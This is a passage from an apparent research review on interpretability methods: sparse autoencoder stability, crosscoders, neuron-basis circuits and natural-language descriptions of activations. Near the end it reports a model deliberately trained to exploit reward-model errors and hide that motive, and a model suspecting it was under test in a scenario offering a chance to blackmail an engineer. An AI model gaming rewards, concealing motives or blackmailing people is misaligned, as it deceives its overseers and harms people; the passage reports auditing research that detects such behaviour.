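In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, even though their automatic descriptions could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned, but the model may not compute with every stable feature. An L1 penalty favors merging "red" and "circle" into one feature in every run, so even a hundred runs could produce the same wrong feature.

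### From small dictionaries to large ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries simply add detail to smaller ones, in which case a researcher could treat a small dictionary as a rough version of a large one. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing information that the feature adds. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same content, which is now counted twice, so the new feature has to replace the similar features already there. By adding features of the first kind and swapping in those of the second, they moved step by step from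 the SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288, and the average error fell along the way.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete.

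The harder problem for containment is that some features in a larger SAE resembled *several* features in a smaller one, as though the larger SAE had combined them. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE instead of a model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction.

The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

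This translation uses a short list of parts, as in the sparse version of $D \approx D'M$, but it loses information. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out a good deal of "Einstein". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. All their GPT-2 SAEs were trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, so the experiment tests dictionary size but not prompt length.

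### Similar scores, different features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* provides the best evidence that a dictionary's usefulness doesn't always depend on how closely its features match those of another dictionary. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smallest budgets. Scores for other uses, such as detecting a concept with one feature, rose or fell with no consistent trend.

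The features converged much more slowly. The researchers used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose, and also reported a looser measure that required only that the encoder and decoder lead to the same partner, however dissimilar. For Gemma-2-2B they found:

| SAE | Training activations | Same partner from encoder and decoder | Also similar enough to count as shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
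| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Features matched across two SAEs can differ in meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature in the smaller-budget SAE was for medical terms, and the one in the reference SAE was for mathematical expressions and code.

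Even these numbers may be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). Each dictionary has at least 16,384 features, so this is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different starting weights would probably have overlapped less. Some of the ReLU SAEs also had around 1,000 features active per token, far above the usual range, so their good reconstruction isn't surprising.

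The study also includes a proof that SAEs trained on less data will eventually match those trained on more. The proof assumes, among other things, that all the best possible dictionaries are identical except for the order of their features. Since that is the point in dispute, the proof is most useful for showing how much one has to assume to reach its conclusion.

Another experiment varied which activations were used for training but not how many. Choosing activations that were as different from one another as possible made features easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but made reconstruction worse. The chosen activations were also larger, with an average length 19–29% above normal. Two dictionaries can therefore have quite different training data even when their activations come from the same stream of text.

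### Different text and different lengths

The closest thing to a comparison between short-text and long-text dictionaries appears in an appendix to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024). It compares two sets of SAEs for the layers of Pythia-70M, all with 32,768 features:

| | Trained by Lan and colleagues | Trained by EleutherAI |
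|---|---|---|
| Text | RedPajama | The Pile |
| Sequence length | 256 tokens | 2,049 tokens |
| Training budget | 100 million tokens | 8.2 billion tokens |
| Active features per token | 32 | 16 |

Lan and colleagues look for a map between dictionaries rather than for identical directions. They pair the features whose activity on the same tokens correlates most, discard pairs that respond mainly to things like punctuation, and test whether the paired directions have a similar arrangement. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds weighted sums of the coordinates in each dictionary that rise and fall together across the pairs, and averages their correlations. A score near 1 means a linear map can turn much of one arrangement into the other. Random pairings usually score close to 0.

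The two sets of SAEs were fairly similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 and had almost nothing in common at layers 2 and 4. Only about 4.6% of feature pairs remained after filtering, so even the higher similarity scores apply to only a small part of each dictionary.

Length may not explain this, because four things differ at once, and the training budget differs by a factor of 82. It is also unclear why sequence length would matter at every other layer. Two SAEs trained on RedPajama that differed only in their seeds had an average same-layer score of 0.376, where identical dictionaries would score 1. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from seeds and short training.

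This comparison also can't settle the matter because Lan and colleagues measured activity on passages of at most 200 tokens. If the EleutherAI SAEs had learned features that appear only a thousand tokens into a text, those features would have been inactive throughout.

Lan and colleagues also trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, compared them with the RedPajama ones, and again found a mixture of similarity and dissimilarity. This fits a case study of refusal by Kissane and colleagues (2024), which they cite as finding that SAEs depend heavily on their training data. But without matching seed comparisons for each kind of text, it is difficult to say how much of the difference comes from the text.

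One response is to train dictionaries on text that the model itself generates. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one such method, FaithfulSAE, which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2025. Cho and colleagues argue that text from other sources is partly unlike the text the model was trained on, and they report that dictionaries trained on the model's own text agree better across seeds. This advantage might not carry over to long prompts. The model may rarely produce anything like the tenants' minutes when it generates text freely, and dictionaries can agree closely on the kind of text they were trained on while describing other text badly.

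### Base models, chat models and crosscoders

A chat model is usually a base model with further training, and most of its internal activity may stay the same. At layer 12 of Google's Gemma-1-2B, SAEs for the base and chat versions had an SVCCA score of 0.84, and about half of the feature pairs remained after filtering. Typically only about a fifth remained in comparisons between different models. Lan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found features transfer between base and fine-tuned models.

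A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each dictionary, gave a score of only 0.25 for the same pair of models. So a linear map can relate the two sets of directions quite well, but it has to stretch or squeeze the space. SVCCA gave a much lower score for Llama than for Gemma. The score was 0.3 between an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and a base Llama 3.1, with 7% of pairs remaining, but the SAEs in that comparison also differed in size and type.

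Crosscoders avoid matching altogether by learning one dictionary for two sets of activations. If $x^{1}$ and $x^{2}$ are the activations of two models for the same token, a crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from both and uses it to reconstruct each:

$$f = \sigma\big(W^{1}_{\text{enc}}x^{1} + W^{2}_{\text{enc}}x^{2} + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{1} = W^{1}_{\text{dec}}f + b^{1}, \qquad \hat{x}^{2} = W^{2}_{\text{dec}}f + b^{2}$$

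Each feature has one strength and two directions, one for each model. A feature is specific to the first model if its direction for the second has a length near zero. It is shared if both directions have substantial lengths, even if the two directions differ.

Crosscoders could be useful for studying the effect of prompt length. A researcher could run one model twice on the same token, first with the whole document before it and then with only the last 100 tokens, and train a crosscoder on the two activations. Features specific to the first run would be candidates for information that came from further back. The method makes shared features easier to find, but it also makes them more likely, because one shared feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate features that are active together. A crosscoder might therefore represent two concepts as one feature when they merely occur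 together.

### The case for a common set of features

Peng and colleagues argue that the disagreement between dictionaries is to be expected if a single set of basic, or "atomic", features exists. Their theory assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a set of $M$, that different sums don't nearly cancel, and that all combinations of $K$ concepts occur with varied strengths.

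Under these conditions, they prove that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. Any dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least $K$ directions for some activations. If it has fewer than $M$ directions in total, it must use at least $2K$ for some activations.

A trained SAE has too few features to reach this ideal. Peng and colleagues derive predictions for such SAEs from the recovery principle, their result that a well-fitted dictionary finds the most common concepts first. They predict that many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different text should share the features that are common in both texts, and that a large enough SAE should have general features alongside specific ones.

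They tested these on two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features.

- Of the 4,096 features in one mid-sized SAE for each model, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match in *every* larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. When the researchers matched features by their activity instead of their direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.
- SAEs of 16,384 features shared between 26% and 59% of their directions across five different selections of training text. One comparison split the text by whether it came from datasets built on Wikipedia. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave mostly 0% and at most 15%.
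- On three hierarchies of concepts (word beginnings, places and species), both general and specific features were easiest to find at the two largest sizes. The largest Gemini SAE had 114,762 pairs of a general and a more specific feature, with chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

The first result is direct evidence against the idea that larger SAEs only split features into smaller ones, and the second shows that dictionaries trained on different text can still be related.

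About 2,900 of the 4,096 features in the smaller SAE persist in the one with 131,072. They are most of the smaller SAE but only about 2% of the larger one, so their persistence is little evidence about the other 98%, which include the rarer and more specific features.

The theory is also compatible with falling overlap at larger sizes, as in Paulo and Belrose's results. Suppose the frequency of concept $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. The total frequency of all concepts beyond the $m$th is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the recovery principle guarantees concept $i$ when

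$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{C}{m}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad i \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

With $C = 1$ for simplicity, the guarantee covers 64 features (1.6%) in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 (0.3%) in one of 131,072, so the guaranteed share falls as the dictionary grows. These percentages are not predictions of how many features SAEs will recover, because in simulations SAEs recovered a far larger share than the proof guarantees.

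Peng and colleagues report nearly the opposite effect of dictionary size from Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues find that the large dictionary has composite features, such as "Einstein", made of parts that a small dictionary already has. Peng and colleagues find the composites in the small dictionary, where one feature responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Their largest SAE has a separate feature for each.

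Being able to write one dictionary's directions as sums of another's doesn't show which dictionary is more basic. Comparing SAEs with different sparsity might help settle this. Leask and colleagues' SAEs used about 35 to 44 active features per token at every size, which encourages a large SAE to merge concepts so that it needs fewer active features. Peng and colleagues let the number rise from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. They predict that composite features in large dictionaries will split into separate concepts when the SAE can use enough features per token. They report a sign of this in their own SAEs, where the median similarity between features for different two-letter word beginnings was 0.144 with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the largest SAE.

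The weakest part of Peng and colleagues' evidence is the choice of models. Both models turn a whole text into a single vector and don't generate text. The evidence that features are unstable comes from models that generate text, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. A token's activation in such a model has to help predict the next token, and may hold information that is only useful to a later layer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, their results may apply better to dictionaries trained on whole-passage vectors than to ordinary ones trained on token activations.

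Their comparison across texts also needs a baseline from SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. If those SAEs shared 60% of their features, then 59% across different texts would mean that changing the text had little effect. If they shared 95%, the text would matter a great deal. Principal components are not much of a substitute, since small changes in the data can rotate components of similar importance.

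The two models' dictionaries also partly agree. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini SAE matched features in the largest Nemotron SAE when the threshold for correlation between their activity was 0.7, and about 27,000 did at 0.5. The shared features include quite specialised ones, such as features for mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch.

### Training for agreement

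Two dictionaries with identical directions could still describe a prompt differently. In the earlier example, the activation $(3, 4)$ equals both 3 × "French" + 4 × "city" and 5 × "Paris", so one encoder could produce the first description and another the second, both without error. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen to SAEs more generally, so matching directions does not guarantee that two explanations will agree.

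They then look for conditions that rule it out. The main one is that reconstruction should roughly preserve length:

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is a list of strengths and $\delta$ is a small number. Subtracting the second description of $(3, 4)$ from the first gives $z = (3, 4, -5)$. Its squared length is 50, but $Dz$ is zero because both descriptions produce the same activation, so the condition fails by as much as it can.

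Checking every possible combination of features would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for features active on pairs of inputs that occur in the data. If "Paris" never appeared in the data on its own, for example, its conflict with "French" and "city" might never arise. They also let features have negative strengths, since ordinary SAEs often use two features for a direction and its opposite when one would do. The resulting SAEs had lower reconstruction error and were more stable than standard TopK SAEs.

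The guarantee applies only to observed inputs, so it doesn't cover combinations of features that a long prompt may activate but the training text never did. A related proof in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also requires special conditions for sparse descriptions to be unique.

Agreement can also come from training several dictionaries together. Paulo and Belrose mention that Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two TopK SAEs from different seeds while forcing them to align, and found that this improved the SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues took a simpler approach. They pooled features from several independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly tuned the result. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

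Pooling is an easy precaution for anyone who wants to publish an explanation based on single features. But it selects for features that appear in many runs, and a feature for a rare concept in a long document may be missing from most of them.

### How to isolate length

A clean comparison of dictionaries trained on short and long texts would use the same model, layer, SAE type, dictionary size and number of active features for both. It would also train both on the same number of activations, with the same number of updates.

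Short prompts and long documents usually differ in subject and style, so the experiment should train both dictionaries on the same long documents. One dictionary would learn from activations computed with all the preceding text as context, and the other from activations for the same tokens with only the last 128 tokens as context. Cutting the documents into 128-token pieces instead would produce 16 times as many first tokens as cutting them into 2,048-token pieces, and first tokens have massive activations. The researchers should leave these tokens out or treat them separately.

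Each condition also needs several seeds, because a single pair of dictionaries can't separate the effect of text length from the variation between seeds. Suppose two long-text dictionaries share 50% of their features on average, and so do two short-text ones. If a long-text and a short-text dictionary share 48%, length has changed very little, whereas 20% would mean it has changed a lot. The seeds must also be independent. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between them may partly reflect that.

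The researchers would then have to compare the features' directions and their activity at each position, on long text as well as short. They should also explain the same prompts with each dictionary, since two dictionaries might share few features and still attribute the answer to the same paragraph of a document, or share most features but differ on the one that determined the answer.

Training one dictionary on both short and long text, as the nested SAE does for turns and tokens, would remove the need to match features afterwards. But it wouldn't show whether the model itself uses the same features for both, because the training would have forced a common description on them.

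## Explanations without a learned dictionary

A model's neurons don't change when someone retrains a dictionary, and a graph built from them doesn't need error nodes for what a dictionary missed. Researchers turned to dictionaries because most neurons seemed to have no single meaning. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that this judgement was mistaken. If they are right, some of the difficulty in explaining long prompts may come from the dictionaries. Any difficulty that remains when researchers use neurons instead must come from the model or from something that both approaches leave out.

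### The dispute over superposition

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. Some of that evidence was Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

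Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had a clear meaning. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should instead combine unrelated concepts.

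The evidence on language models is more preliminary. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each of these "poles" separately. In audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so comparing the two results doesn't show which change mattered more.

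The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to neighbouring patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". This history explains why the neuron responds to all three patterns, but a reader who finds it active still has to work out which one activated it. Cammarata warns that the figure changes with the threshold for counting weak activity, and treats it as a rough guide.

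*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, and describes each pattern separately. On three open models, its descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than those from methods that describe a neuron in a single pass. The distinct patterns could still be related in Cammarata's sense, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a separate meaning.

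*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that even neurons with several unrelated meanings wouldn't prove superposition. Suppose a model with two neurons represents one concept as $(0.7, 0.7)$ and another as $(0.7, -0.7)$. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere.

Conversely, even if each neuron had a single meaning, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models close to full capacity. On this view, superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream needs more compression because so many neurons write to it. For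 example, a 32-layer model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and four times as many neurons per layer has 524,288 neurons writing to the stream, or 128 for each dimension. Their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has one meaning.

The dispute is unsettled. Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from an image model, and the counts for language models depend on disputed definitions. If Linsefors is right, transcoders may be unnecessary for MLPs while SAEs remain useful for the residual stream.

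### How well neurons can be described

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published that November, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these sub-networks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

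If the original loss was 2.0, an increase of 2.9% makes the right token about 6% less probable on average. That drop is modest, but a layer with 10,000 neurons would still have 780 active for each token, whereas the CLT for the 18-layer research model used 88 features per token across all its layers. Average loss may also hide damage to particular abilities. The paper separately covers restoring reasoning with a class of activations it calls "double-negative".

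Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easier test than finding every activation in a large collection. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is 95% accurate on both active and inactive passages. It would find 95 of the 100 but also flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

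In a second, more demanding test, the judge simulated how strongly a neuron activated on each token in passages where it was strongly active. Using these simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

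In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The share of neurons with several meanings could be higher, because a neuron could contribute one concept in a text about music and another in a text about tax without ever contributing both together. But the rate of simultaneous contributions is more relevant to explaining a single prompt.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

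### Circuits made of neurons

A readable neuron is useful for explaining an answer only if a manageable number of neurons produce that answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For a set of neurons $C$ in a model $M$, they measured

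$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb. $m(C)$ is this difference when every neuron outside $C$ is fixed at its average over a dataset. For $m(M\setminus C)$ the neurons in $C$ are fixed instead, and for $m(\varnothing)$ all of them are. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit alone gives 3.8, the rest of the model gives 0.2, and fixing everything gives 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness 0.05. Unlike the completeness score of an attribution graph, this one should be close to zero, because the logit difference should nearly vanish without the circuit.

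About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, which made neuron circuits about as small as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, closed the remaining size gap with SAE circuits.

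If the averages come from sentences built on the same template, they preserve whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons would then explain how the model chooses between singular and plural, but not everything it needs to continue the sentence.

Arora and colleagues also traced 50 questions like the Dallas example, using the chat version of the model. For the Dallas example itself, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any one of the groups except "state" altered the top answer.

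The same intermediate step appears in a different model and without a dictionary, which is good evidence that it isn't an artifact of the CLT. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, as others had chosen supernodes. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why the 2025 comparison came out differently

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons. Their neuron baseline set every neuron below a certain strength to zero, and they checked how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. The newer studies measure different things:

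| Study | Model | Neurons kept | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | The most strongly active | How often the top token is unchanged on varied passages |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Those with the largest estimated effect on the answer | Logit difference on short agreement sentences |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The most strongly active 7.8% | Rise in average prediction loss |

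A strongly active neuron may be irrelevant to a particular answer, so choosing neurons by their effect on the answer should give smaller circuits than choosing them by how strongly they activate. Arora and colleagues object that the 2025 study never tried the obvious alternative of keeping its tracing method but replacing the CLT with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves written that this substitution would still produce useful insights.

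Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not CLTs. Their circuit sizes also don't show how readable the neurons are, whereas Ameisen and colleagues marked the threshold at which neurons became about as interpretable as features. The 2025 result therefore still holds for its own test, but it doesn't show that neurons are unsuitable for tracing, and the late-layer results in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* favoured neurons.

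### Neurons on longer prompts

Replacing features with neurons doesn't explain attention, because RelP freezes attention just as circuit tracing does. Binding therefore remains a problem too. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours, offers a tentative lead. It reports entity-tracking patterns in Gemma-2-2B's neurons that become visible only when the analysis is restricted to neurons that affect the answer.

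Length may be harder to manage with neurons than with features. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes. In the 32-layer model described above, the 2,700-token minutes of the tenants' meeting would produce about 1.4 billion neuron activations before any selection. Arora and colleagues keep only nodes responsible for at least 0.5% of the output. RelP preserves the total influence from layer to layer, so if all contributions were positive, at most 200 nodes per layer could pass. The threshold keeps the graph small at any length, but it would exclude influence spread thinly over many tokens.

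The published tests barely address this problem. Arora and colleagues used sentences and questions of about ten words or fewer, and Shone and Dunlap's examples are short factual questions. Tigges and colleagues used a large collection of text, but they tested descriptions of one neuron at a time, not explanations of answers. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of prompts matters because a main reason for studying models this way is to explain behaviour in situations nobody anticipated.

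### Describing an activation in sentences

Instead of a list of neurons or features, a researcher could ask for a description in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to provide one. The first model, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they minimise

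$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation comes from. The researchers insert the activation into the verbaliser's prompt where a token's vector would normally go. An untrained copy responds with nonsense, so they first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor can recover the activation from its description. The variance explained rises from about 30–40% to 60–80%.

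The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also used five tests in which they knew roughly what the activations should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

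Editing a description is a more direct test. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break referred to a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, and "habit" with "house". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

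Descriptions also did well where a dictionary had no suitable feature. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide this motive. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the motive without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

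That result doesn't show exactly where the information came from. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights held some knowledge of the reward model's errors. Its explanations may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the activations.

### Fluent but false

Descriptions often contain false statements. For example, the verbaliser wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

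Reconstruction is a weak check on a description's details. Suppose 2% of an activation's squared length represents which city belongs to Bob, and the vectors for different cities have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Leaving the city out of the description adds an error of 2%, and giving the wrong city adds 4%. A description can contain this mistake and still score well, because the trained autoencoders already leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained. In practice, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

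A reader can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's computation that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so its explanation may add information that it inferred itself. Given an activation that contains "Texas" and "capital", it might write "Austin" even if the model under study has not yet retrieved that name.

The researchers therefore use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they test in other ways. In one case, Opus 4.6 correctly reported a sum as 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. An attribution graph confirmed that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the calculator's.

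### Descriptions of long texts

Some texts in these tests were much longer than those in the neuron studies, including conversations and responses of several thousand tokens. The verbaliser still takes only one activation at a time, and each activation needs its own description. Describing every token of the tenants' minutes at one layer would produce about 1.35 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for describing every token of transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

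Reading descriptions at only a sample of tokens can miss important content. To find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and some of its responses openly mentioned the suspicion. Reading the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than reading the responses did. The descriptions didn't mention it even at tokens next to where the response did.

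Sentences can express binding more clearly than a pooled list of features, since "Bob lives in London" states the pairing directly. But it is hard to know whether the sentence is true of the activation. One could test this by swapping the cities in the prompt and checking whether the descriptions change to match, including at tokens after both names.

A correct description still wouldn't show how the model matched Bob to London, because it covers only one activation. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a "natural language transcoder" that would describe what happens between two layers. Its descriptions could also be fluent but false, like those of a single activation, and checking them would require intervening on the layers in between.
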